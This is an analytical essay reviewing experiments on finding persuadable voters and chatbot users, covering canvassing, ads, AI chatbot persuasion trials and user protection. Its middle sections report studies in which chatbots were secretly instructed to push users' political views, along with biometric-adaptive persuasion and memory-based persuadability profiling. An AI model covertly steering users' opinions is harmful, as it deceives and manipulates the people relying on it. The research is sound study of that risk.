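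Among those who chose between Obama and his Republican challenger, Mitt Romney, support for Obama was about 2 percentage points higher in the group assigned to get a call. Volunteers had reached only 38% of that group. If the calls had no effect on people the volunteers didn't reach, the effect on those they did reach was about 2/0.38, or 5.3 points. That is large for one phone call, although it applies only to the kind of people who answer surveys by phone. The respondents' average age was 60, and 91% were white.

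The campaign later used automated calls to find out how long the effect lasted.

| Time since the call | People in the comparison | Effect on those reached (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 days | 15,235 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 6–10 weeks | 2,575 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 12–16 weeks | 3,354 | −1.2 | 4.1 |

Nickerson concludes that about 80% of the effect remained after 6 to 10 weeks and that it had disappeared by 12 weeks. The follow-up surveys are too small to establish this. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 13 points for the first follow-up and from about −9 to 7 points for the second. The effect may have faded steadily, or it may already have disappeared by the first follow-up.

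The main purpose of the experiment was to learn who responded. The campaign's analysts combined the results with its voter database to build an uplift model, which gave voters a persuasion score. The campaign used this score to target television adverts, digital adverts and volunteers' work. However, people who respond to a volunteer's phone call in February may not be the ones who respond to a television advert in October. The campaign also ran separate experiments in its large mail programmes to model who would respond to each mailing.

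Nickerson reports that the campaign validated the score in several ways. The most obvious was to check whether people with high scores were more likely to answer "undecided" in its polls. They were, but being undecided is only a proxy for persuadability. A score that identified people who ignore politics would pass the same check, even if no call changed their minds. The check is also somewhat inconsistent with the campaign's measure of persuasion, which left out undecided people. One reason Nickerson gives for leaving them out is that standard voter records poorly predict who is undecided, so including them adds noise to a model.

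A held-out test would have been better evidence, but this experiment was too small for a good one, even though it was the largest any campaign had run on volunteers' persuasion calls. The standard error on the average effect was 2.1 points, so the standard error on the difference in effect between the high-scoring and low-scoring halves would be about 4.2. The true difference would have to be about 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so practically all the persuasion would have to happen in one half. Even this assumes that every respondent is used for the test, with none left for building the model. The score may have worked well, but we can't tell from the published results.

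### Average effects near zero

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own. The studies covered post, phone calls, home visits and adverts from real campaigns. The table gives the average effects on people's choice of candidate or their vote on a ballot measure.

| Type of election and contact | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
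|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months (earlier studies) | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, visits and calls in the last two months (with the new studies) | 0.6 | −0.5 to 1.7 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
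| Primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

Kalla and Broockman's best estimate from the earlier studies is that contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They attribute this to party labels and to how much voters have already heard. By October, most people know which candidate belongs to their party and have learned as much about the race as they want to remember. Ballot measures carry no party label, so a leaflet or a conversation can have a larger effect. The estimate for primaries is too uncertain to show whether contact can also have a larger effect there.

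Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result. The nine new studies were with Working America, an organisation affiliated with the American trade union federation AFL-CIO. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, its canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In 2016, they raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points in late August and early September, but the effect had disappeared by election day. When they repeated the same canvassing in October, it had no detectable effect. Television adverts for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, also moved voters early in the race, by about 5 points, but that effect vanished within a week, and the adverts had no clear effect later on.

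These findings also weaken the case for the Obama score. The calls used to build it took place at least eight months before the election, when persuasion is easier but tends not to last. Nickerson accepts that the people whose views shifted may have returned to their usual party by November.

Kalla points out in an interview with Veatch, *7 Questions with Joshua Kalla on Political Persuasion*, that some group could still be persuadable even when the average effect is near zero. Kalla and Broockman found no clear sign that independents, the obvious candidates, respond more. The average effect among people with no party preference was 4.3 points, with an interval from −5 to 14. When the researchers added people who lean towards a party, it was −0.1 points, with an interval from −5 to 5.

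### Working America's responsive groups

Working America used its experiments to look for less obvious groups. It invited voters by post to take an online survey on many topics, and later sent canvassers to the homes of those who took it. The canvassers argued for a candidate with a randomly chosen part of the group and asked the rest about something unrelated, such as where they get their news. A second survey then measured the opinions of everyone who had come to the door. Because the comparison group had also come to the door, the experiment avoided the problem in the Obama trial, where most people assigned a call never took it.

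In North Carolina, the canvassers talked about the 2016 races for president and Senate, and left a flyer about the race for governor. The flyer attacked the Republican governor, Pat McCrory, for the economic cost of a law restricting which toilets transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond well to the flyer and white voters badly. The organisation had not expected this, and it then took many white voters off its list.

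The evidence for this difference was thin. Only 459 people took the follow-up survey, and about 73 of them (16%) were black. The standard error for the whole sample was 2.3 points. If black respondents' answers varied about as much as everyone else's, the standard error for them alone would be nearly 6 points, so an estimated gap of less than about 12 points between black voters and the rest would be hard to tell from chance.

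Kalla and Broockman then studied the canvassing that followed in North Carolina and Ohio, where Working America had also concentrated on the voters its experiments suggested were most responsive. Because these later visits weren't randomised, the researchers surveyed a panel of voters five times and compared how opinions changed among those who received a visit and those who didn't. This difference-in-differences design assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the visits. It is less reliable than randomisation, because the opinions of people who open the door to a canvasser in October may already be changing differently from those of people who don't.

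| Race | Effect in the randomised experiment (95% interval) | Effect after the change in targeting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, president | 0.0 (−4.0 to 3.9) | 2.8 (0.3 to 5.2) |
| Ohio, Senate | −0.1 (−5.9 to 5.7) | −0.8 (−4.8 to 3.2) |
| North Carolina, president | −1.3 (−5.1 to 2.6) | −1.0 (−3.9 to 1.9) |
| North Carolina, Senate | 2.2 (−3.9 to 8.4) | 2.5 (−3.4 to 8.4) |
| North Carolina, governor (flyer) | 3.7 (−0.8 to 8.2) | 3.5 (−0.4 to 7.4) |

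Only the estimate for Ohio's presidential race rose noticeably, and the intervals overlap so much that even this rise could be chance. Canvassers spoke to only about 140 of the 6,202 people in the North Carolina panel and about 160 of the 3,545 in the Ohio panel. Some of the North Carolina visits took place before the experiment had finished, so its results could not have guided them. The later data did show the same split between black and white voters over the flyer, which gives the original finding some support.

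In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a briefing for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman say that the experiments let Working America gain 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than it would have by relying on polls, experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, they say, the targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. They give no margin of error for either figure and don't explain how they calculated them.

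They may have counted each voter who switched sides as two votes, one lost by the opponent and one gained by the candidate. That would double the 2.8 points from Ohio to 5.6. The Senate figure is harder to match, because the only positive estimate for a Senate race after the change in targeting is North Carolina's 2.5 points, or 5 when doubled. In the full paper, Kalla and Broockman call the evidence for these exceptions tentative and accept that the results could be flukes. The full paper is the better guide, and it shows that the approach may have worked in one race, but not that a campaign can expect 5 or 9 extra votes from every 100 conversations.

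Working America has since used the method on a much larger scale. In a fundraising letter, Morrison (2023) says the organisation ran 225 randomised trials before the 2022 elections to choose its messages and targets. According to the letter, the most persuadable voters were usually people of colour, including many in cities, whom Democratic campaigns normally remind to vote but don't try to persuade. This resembles the North Carolina result, so race may predict the response to this organisation's messages in more than one election. But a search through 225 trials will turn up many groups that look responsive by chance, and an organisation asking for donations has an incentive to report its best results.

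Morrison also reports a gain of 6.9 votes per 100 contacts, give or take 1.4, from a three-state study by Kalla and Broockman. That figure is for people who were already members of Working America. It suggests that a message works better on people who have a relationship with the sender, but it is little evidence of how well a model can pick out persuadable strangers.

### Voters with a reason to switch

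In a 2008 Senate race in Oregon, an abortion-rights group used a survey instead of an experiment to decide whom to contact. Kalla and Broockman describe how the group worked with the researchers Todd Rogers and David Nickerson to ask voters about abortion, then wrote only to those who supported abortion rights. Many of these people didn't know that the Republican senator seeking re-election had a mixed record on the issue. The letters corrected their beliefs about the senator and shifted their votes by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6.

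The group had a specific reason to expect these voters to change their minds, because they disagreed with the senator on an important issue and didn't know it. Hersh says campaigns lack this kind of information, and the group had to collect it by surveying voters. Most voters don't answer such surveys, so the approach reaches few people. Kalla and Broockman add that senators rarely disagree so strongly with voters on such a familiar issue.

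Everyone in the experiment supported abortion rights, so it shows that the letters worked on these people, but not that they worked better on them than they would have on others. Opponents of abortion would presumably have reacted differently, and the group left them out for fear of driving them towards the senator.

### Adverts

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck looked for differences in response on a much larger scale. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they tested 49 adverts on 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments of the same design. The average effects were small and similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. They concluded that the effectiveness of adverts "does not vary greatly from person to person" (quoted in Harukawa, 2021). If so, a campaign gains little by choosing its audience or its adverts more carefully.

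The result is good evidence against large differences between broad groups of voters. It doesn't rule out a small group that responds strongly, such as the Oregon voters, because such a group would hardly affect the average for independents or Democrats. The adverts in the study were about presidential candidates, on whom most people already have firm views.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) measured how social media adverts affected turnout, rather than opinions, in the 2020 US presidential election. The $8.9 million advertising programme supported Joe Biden against Donald Trump and ran for eight months in five closely contested states. It was aimed at two million voters whom the campaign considered persuadable and who had low or moderate knowledge of politics. The adverts raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who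 leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Because turnout is a public record, the researchers didn't have to rely on people willing to answer surveys.

The difference between the two groups is only 0.7 points, which is why the experiment needed so many participants. The groups were divided by which candidate they were predicted to support, something campaigns routinely estimate for each voter. That estimate helped to predict how adverts would affect people's turnout, but the experiment doesn't show whether the adverts changed anyone's choice of candidate.

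Tailoring may offer more when the subject is a policy. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested adverts on policy issues and used the results to choose which one to show each person. In the study where all the adverts aimed to change the same policy opinion, tailoring was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the best single advert. Choosing by several traits brought no detectable benefit over choosing by one. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but is "clearly not mind control". A 70% gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single advert moves opinion by 2 points, tailoring would add 1.4.

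These results may be consistent with those of Coppock and colleagues. People may differ in which arguments persuade them about a policy they have barely considered, yet react in much the same way to one more advert about Donald Trump. Participants in the policy experiments were also surveyed straight after they saw the adverts, so the gains from tailoring might not last until people vote.

### What a prediction costs and how long it lasts

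A campaign that uses an experiment to choose its targets has to run it early enough to act on the results, but late enough that voters will still respond in the same way. Working America finished its main Ohio experiment in September and used the results in the final weeks before the November election. The Obama campaign relied on responses from the previous winter. Working America's timing is safer, but it leaves little time to collect enough data, and the campaign has to start again for the next election.

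Experiments also use resources that could go towards winning votes. The Obama trial took more than a third of the campaign's volunteer calling capacity for about a month. If the 5.3-point effect held for every completed call, the volunteers persuaded about 2,900 people, or one for every 120 numbers they tried. That effect had probably faded well before the election.

Kalla told Veatch that newer designs, which survey people online before and after contact, cut the cost of experiments on phone calls and home visits by 98%. This makes them affordable for a local campaign, but mainly for measuring average effects. Working America's first follow-up survey after its August experiment in Ohio reached 385 people. Judging by the precision of those results, a campaign would need to survey roughly 1,300 to 2,800 people, depending on the race, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference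 in how two halves of the electorate respond.

Adverts don't need volunteers, but their effects are so small that each extra vote is expensive. The 2020 programme cost about $4.45 for each person in the experiment, including those assigned to see none of its adverts. With a 0.4-point effect, the programme would have to reach 250 Biden supporters to gain one extra vote, at a cost of at least $1,100.

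The 2026 midterm elections may eventually provide better evidence. Before the vote, *You like Ike* (Pazzanese, 2026) reported strategists' predictions that AI would transform American politics, and *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that campaigns were trying automated text conversations to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. These predictions and trials don't establish whether campaigns have become better at choosing whom to contact. That would take randomised comparisons, whose results can be slow to appear; the study of the 2020 adverts came out in 2023.

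For now, most campaigns can predict who supports them much better than whom they can persuade, and reminding supporters to vote is often the better use of a canvasser's time. In a separate North Carolina experiment in 2016, Working America's visits raised turnout by about 2 points among the people canvassers spoke to. Its persuasion visits that autumn had no clear average effect, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers would have gained fewer votes by spending their time on persuasion instead of turnout. A campaign that has already contacted its likely supporters, or one working on a ballot measure, has more reason to pay for an experiment to find persuadable voters.

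## Results from experiments with AI chatbots

Persuadable people should be easier to find with chatbots than with leaflets or canvassers, because chatbots move opinions much further. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested chatbots on 76,977 British adults and found that a persuasive conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. With an average effect that large, people could differ widely in how far they move, and a trial needs far fewer participants to detect large differences than small ones.

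In most of these trials, researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The results show how much people's views change when they have that conversation. In everyday use the topic may never come up, so users also differ in how often a chatbot has a chance to persuade them.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations in one experiment. The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they paid each user for every week with at least ten conversations, on any subjects the user chose.

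For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to use only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Another 632 people used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then in the final survey had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The remaining 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot and had a survey conversation about autumn.

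Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views of universal basic income by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points.

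The hidden persuader had few opportunities, mentioning UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it comes up naturally when people discuss work or money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never saw a mention.

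The secret instructions had a smaller effect than the open conversation only partly because fewer people heard an argument for the assigned side. The instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, it moved them by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages about UBI were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version.

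Timing may matter too, because the survey came immediately after the open conversation. Hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099 standard deviations among people who gave the chatbot an opening to raise UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who gave it one in the seven days before. These figures suggest that some of the effect fades quickly, although people who happened to discuss money or jobs just before the survey may differ from the rest.

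Hidden persuasion can work better when the conversation is certain to happen. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot. For a random half of the users, they secretly told the chatbot to defend social media's effects on mental health. Compared with a balanced chatbot, this moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

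### Who moved in the field experiment

Velez and colleagues tried to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings to raise UBI. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks under the secret instructions and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. The third of users with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

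Users with more predicted openings were no more persuaded. For each additional standard deviation of predicted openings, the estimated effect changed by −0.003 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038. However, the experiment was too small to show that extra conversations have no effect. Users in the hidden-persuasion group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations, so if every conversation had the same effect, each would have moved users by about 0.03 standard deviations. The top third would then have moved only about 0.03 more than the bottom third, which is less than the standard error of about 0.044 on that difference.

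The prediction could still help a company identify which users would discuss a subject. But it came from a propensity model of conversations, and it did not show which users would change their minds.

The table shows how the effects varied between other groups, in standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued.

| Users before the experiment | Hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
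| Trusted the service | 0.060 | – |
| Did not trust it | 0.021 | – |
| Opposed UBI, so heard the case for it | 0.057 | 0.22 |
| Supported UBI, so heard the case against it | 0.022 | 0.42 |
| Everyone | 0.034 | 0.36 |

Hidden persuasion seems to have worked almost three times as well on users who trusted the service, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Judging by that p-value, the final survey would have needed about 26,000 people, rather than the 2,566 it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

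The researchers also specified 17 subgroups in advance. The effects were larger among the heaviest early users of the service and among people who reported moderate AI use before the study, but most of the differences between subgroups were indistinguishable from chance. It is also hard to see why people with moderate prior use would respond more than those with light or heavy prior use, which is another reason to wait for a second experiment.

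The results for supporters and opponents of UBI are more informative because the order reversed. Supporters moved more in the open conversation, by a gap over three times its standard error, as estimated from the group sizes. Opponents seem to have moved more when the persuasion was hidden, though this gap could be chance. Arguments for UBI were easier for the chatbot to slip in than arguments against it, and it raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations with people assigned the case for UBI and 1.8 with people assigned the case against. A list of persuadable people based on the open conversation would have put supporters first, even though the chatbot had the fewest chances to influence them when its persuasion was hidden.

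The open conversation also doesn't show that supporters of UBI are more persuadable than opponents, because the two groups heard different arguments. The case against UBI may be more convincing than the case for it.

### Starting opinions

The clearest difference between users in these trials is how much they already agree with the chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, compared with 9.4 points overall. Both effects were measured against an untreated group, so regression to the mean can't explain the gap. But people who already agree have less room to move, and someone who moves from 10 to 25 on a 100-point scale still disagrees.

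In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a smaller test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A chatbot moved 99 strong opponents towards the measure by 14.8 points out of 100, and another moved 209 strong supporters away from it by 5.6. The difference of about 9 points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 19, so the opponents may have been far more persuadable than the supporters or hardly more. As with UBI, the two groups also heard opposite arguments.

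The same researchers had chatbots argue for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote, and asking people beforehand whether they were certain to vote helped show who was affected more. Among Trump supporters who were not already certain, those who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot said they were 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to a pro-Harris one. Among those already certain, the difference was 0.8 points. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rather than the pro-Trump one showed differences of 5.2 points if they were not already certain and 0.5 points if they were. The researchers chose this split after seeing the data, but it makes sense because people already certain to vote could not become more likely to.

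Some of the Canadian results look like regression to the mean. After talking to a chatbot that favoured the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, his less certain supporters said they were 5.4 points more likely to vote, while his most certain supporters said they were 1.2 points less likely. Lin and colleagues compared Carney's supporters who had talked to this chatbot with those who had talked to one favouring his opponent, and found a gain of only 0.5 points (interval −1.8 to 2.7).

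People who disagree may be the easiest to move on a rating scale but the hardest to get to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with a non-political conversation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who had. The researchers checked that this pattern was not just because supporters had little room to move on the attitude scale.

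This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the old distinction in campaigning between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. A charity that used attitude change to decide whom to ask for signatures might ask the wrong people first. It might also choose the wrong chatbot, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far each version of the chatbot changed attitudes and how many signatures it gained (0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation.

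### Trust, age and experience with AI

Ranking users by more than their starting opinions requires other traits that predict how much a chatbot will persuade them. Lin and colleagues used causal forests to look for such traits in Canada and Poland, with about 20 characteristics per person. In Canada, the forest relied most on trust in AI, and people with more trust were persuaded more. In Poland, it relied most on age, and older people were persuaded less.

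The researchers present both analyses as exploratory. They measured a characteristic's importance by how often the forest used it to divide people, which doesn't test whether the characteristic matters. They estimated the effects on held-out people, but their graphs show how *predicted* effects vary with each characteristic, so we can't tell from them whether people at the top of the ranking were actually persuaded more than those at the bottom.

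The Canadian forest also had at most 766 people for training and testing. In that experiment, candidate preference differed by about 10 points on average between people who talked to opposing chatbots. Even if the researchers held nobody out, this effect would have to be about 6 points in one half of the sample and 14 in the other for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trust in AI is still worth testing again because the results for it point the same way in the Canadian experiment, the UBI experiment and the Talk2AI study, though none of the three is convincing alone and Talk2AI had no untreated group.

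Trust can also change quickly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a message that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale in this group and by 1.20 points among people who got no message, so the message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

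The true reduction may be larger. Everyone had the conversation, and the researchers chose people who agreed with a misconception, so some of the 1.20 points is probably regression to the mean. If 0.3 points of the change would have occurred without the conversation, the message removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90 points, or 38% of the persuasion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the message's effect by party, dislike of the other party, trust in AI or knowledge of the topic. But with about 536 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if a trait concentrated most of the message's effect in one half of the sample. These tests also looked at who responded to the message about bias, and those may not be the same people who respond to the chatbot. The main result matters more for anyone making a list of persuadable users, because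 a news story about a chatbot's politics could quickly make the list out of date.

People often assume that frequent users of AI are also easily influenced, particularly by sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as sharing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some discussed the decision with an AI model before making it. The model offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it, yet the decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of similarly opposed people who decided without AI.

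This convergence was larger among people who used AI at least weekly (p = 0.02). The advice therefore moved them more, but away from their original leaning, whereas sycophancy would be expected to reinforce it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users have learned to discount a chatbot's agreement and pay attention to its information. The researchers didn't assign people to use AI weekly, so age or education might explain the difference instead. Either way, a list of heavy users is a poor substitute for a list of easily influenced people unless its maker specifies the kind of influence.

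### Tailoring the argument

A chatbot can tailor its argument to each user at almost no extra cost, so many people expected personal information to make it much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this in three ways. The researchers gave some chatbots the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained others on conversations that included details such as age and party, and used a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personal information added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

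| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |

Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment had a similar but less precise result. Removing personal information reduced the chatbots' 9.9-point effect on candidate preference by 1.6 points, with an interval from a 6.0-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. Telling the chatbots to avoid facts reduced the effect by 7.7 points. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that customised political messages were little more persuasive than a generic one.

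Some smaller studies seem more favourable to tailoring. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent. Showing that the information helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, not just with humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for each of Salvi's comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. If half of each 300 debated GPT-4, the information would have to add about 0.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. That is nearly as much as the entire effect of the open conversation about UBI.

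Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found that AI and human persuaders were equally effective on average. The results varied greatly between studies, but neither subject, model nor conversation format explained the variation on its own. A meta-analysis of so few studies provides little evidence about tailoring, and even less about which individuals respond.

The gains may be small partly because an untailored chatbot still adapts to what the user says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a user who cared about cost could say so and get an answer about it. A profile supplied in advance may add little to that. The chatbots in these trials are also much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which might make better use of the same information.

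Selecting the most persuadable users may increase a chatbot's average effect even if tailoring its messages to personal information adds little. Suppose that without personal information, a chatbot moves half its users by 16 points and the other half by 2, and that personal information adds 0.4 points for everyone. Tailoring raises the average effect from 9 points to 9.4, while talking only to the first half raises it to 16. If the chatbot instead moves everyone by 9 points, tailoring adds the same 0.4 and selection adds nothing. An experiment that compares only average effects with and without personal information can't distinguish these cases.

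When conversations are cheap, a company can talk to everyone, and the main downside may be annoying them. In the UBI experiment, hidden persuasion made people 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using the service or recommend it, even though it barely changed their views.

### Heart rate and pupil size

Unlike a profile made beforehand, a headset or watch can record how someone reacts during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

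In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the adaptive chatbot's position (interval 0.06 to 1.07). The gap in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points after the researchers revealed the measurements, but they always did this halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might have caused the drop.

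The effects are large for tailoring, but the experiment doesn't show that the physiological measurements caused them, because the ordinary chatbot received neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the measurements. The measurements therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but Wei and colleagues did not test whether it identified people's emotions correctly.

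The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary chatbot. A more assertive chatbot might be just as persuasive without any sensors. Researchers could test whether accurate measurements matter by giving the model another person's heart rate with the same instructions. With 24 participants, the study was also too small to show whose reactions made them easiest to persuade.

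### What a long memory could change

Most chatbot trials involve a single conversation with a new user. A commercial chatbot may remember its users for years, which could make its advice more persuasive or encourage people to tell it more.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot could use earlier conversations, the second group's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and the third group's had no information about the user. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task about uses for a household object. After the first conversation, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. The chatbot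 with a memory had no earlier conversations to use at that point, so its instructions to be personal may have put people off.

Two results point the other way. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted on average about 0.5 more *plausible* suggestions in the final task (p = 0.027), and the number of personal details they revealed rose about 60% faster from day to day. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the many outcomes they examined, so either could be due to chance. The chatbot also gave advice rather than arguing for a position, and people used it for only five days.

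The UBI experiment lasted longer and also involved some memory. Users who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a document describing their preferences and history. The weekly surveys showed no sign that hidden persuasion worked better over time, but the chatbot's secret instructions did not include learning what had persuaded each user.

In Ebbes and colleagues' study of text-message campaigns, most of the gain from targeting came from using each customer's responses in earlier experiments. A company whose chatbot has a long memory could likewise vary its arguments at random over many months and record how each user's opinions changed. It could then estimate each user's persuadability from their measured responses instead of guessing from age or personality.

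This would be harder than selling phone credit, because the company would have to infer opinions from what users write, and most users rarely mention politics. An opinion that has already shifted may also shift less the next time. Researchers would need a random control group for every argument to find out whether the ranking of users held across topics.

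## Using the estimates to protect vulnerable users

A company that learned how easily each of its users changes their mind could use that knowledge to protect them. For example, it could warn the users a fraudster is most likely to convince, or stop its own chatbot from recommending investments to them. But this knowledge is only a small part of protecting anyone, because the company also has to define the harm it wants to prevent, find the people at risk of it, choose a response and test whether the response helps.

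### From a score to a protection

The definition of harm matters because a large change of mind may do no damage. A bank can count the customers who lose savings to a caller posing as the bank, but a count of users "influenced by a chatbot" would include those it talked out of a false belief. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that advice is often meant to change what people think or do. Anyone assessing the long-term effects of AI therefore has to name an adverse outcome and study how it relates to AI use.

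A person's risk depends on how likely a harmful message is to reach them, how likely they are to act on it and how much they would lose. Persuadability covers only how likely they are to act.

Ways to protect a vulnerable user include a warning, a delayed payment, a spending limit and a call from a trained member of staff. A chatbot company can also change how its model behaves towards the user. Each of these may help some people much more than others, and those it helps most may not be those most at risk. In the invented example below, a fraudster rings a bank's customers and asks them to move their money, and the bank has tested an on-screen warning. Nobody would make the transfer without the fraudster's call, so the share who make it is also the call's treatment effect.

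| Customers | Transfer money without a warning | Transfer money with a warning | Average loss | Total loss per 100 calls without a warning | Saved by the warning per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | 9% | £500 | £5,000 | £500 |
| Recently widowed | 4% | 3.8% | £20,000 | £80,000 | £4,000 |
| Self-employed | 6% | 2% | £3,000 | £18,000 | £12,000 |

Students are the most persuadable, widowed customers lose the most money, and the warning saves the most money among the self-employed. If the bank could warn only one group and chose students, it would save £500 per 100 calls instead of the £12,000 it would save by warning the self-employed. Widowed customers need a different protection, perhaps a delay or a conversation with staff, which the bank would have to test separately.

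Such a test withholds a safeguard from some people at risk, which may seem wrong, but the bank doesn't yet know whether the safeguard works. It can also randomly assign customers to one of two safeguards instead of leaving some with nothing. Another option is to compare customers who score just above its threshold for stepping in with those just below, since the two groups should be very similar.

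### How many flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are vulnerable to a particular harm. A detector correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 16,000 vulnerable people and 49,000 others, a total of 65,000, and misses 4,000 vulnerable people. Only about 25% of the people it flags are vulnerable, because there are 49 other users for every vulnerable one. The flag is still informative, since only 0.4% of the people it doesn't flag are vulnerable.

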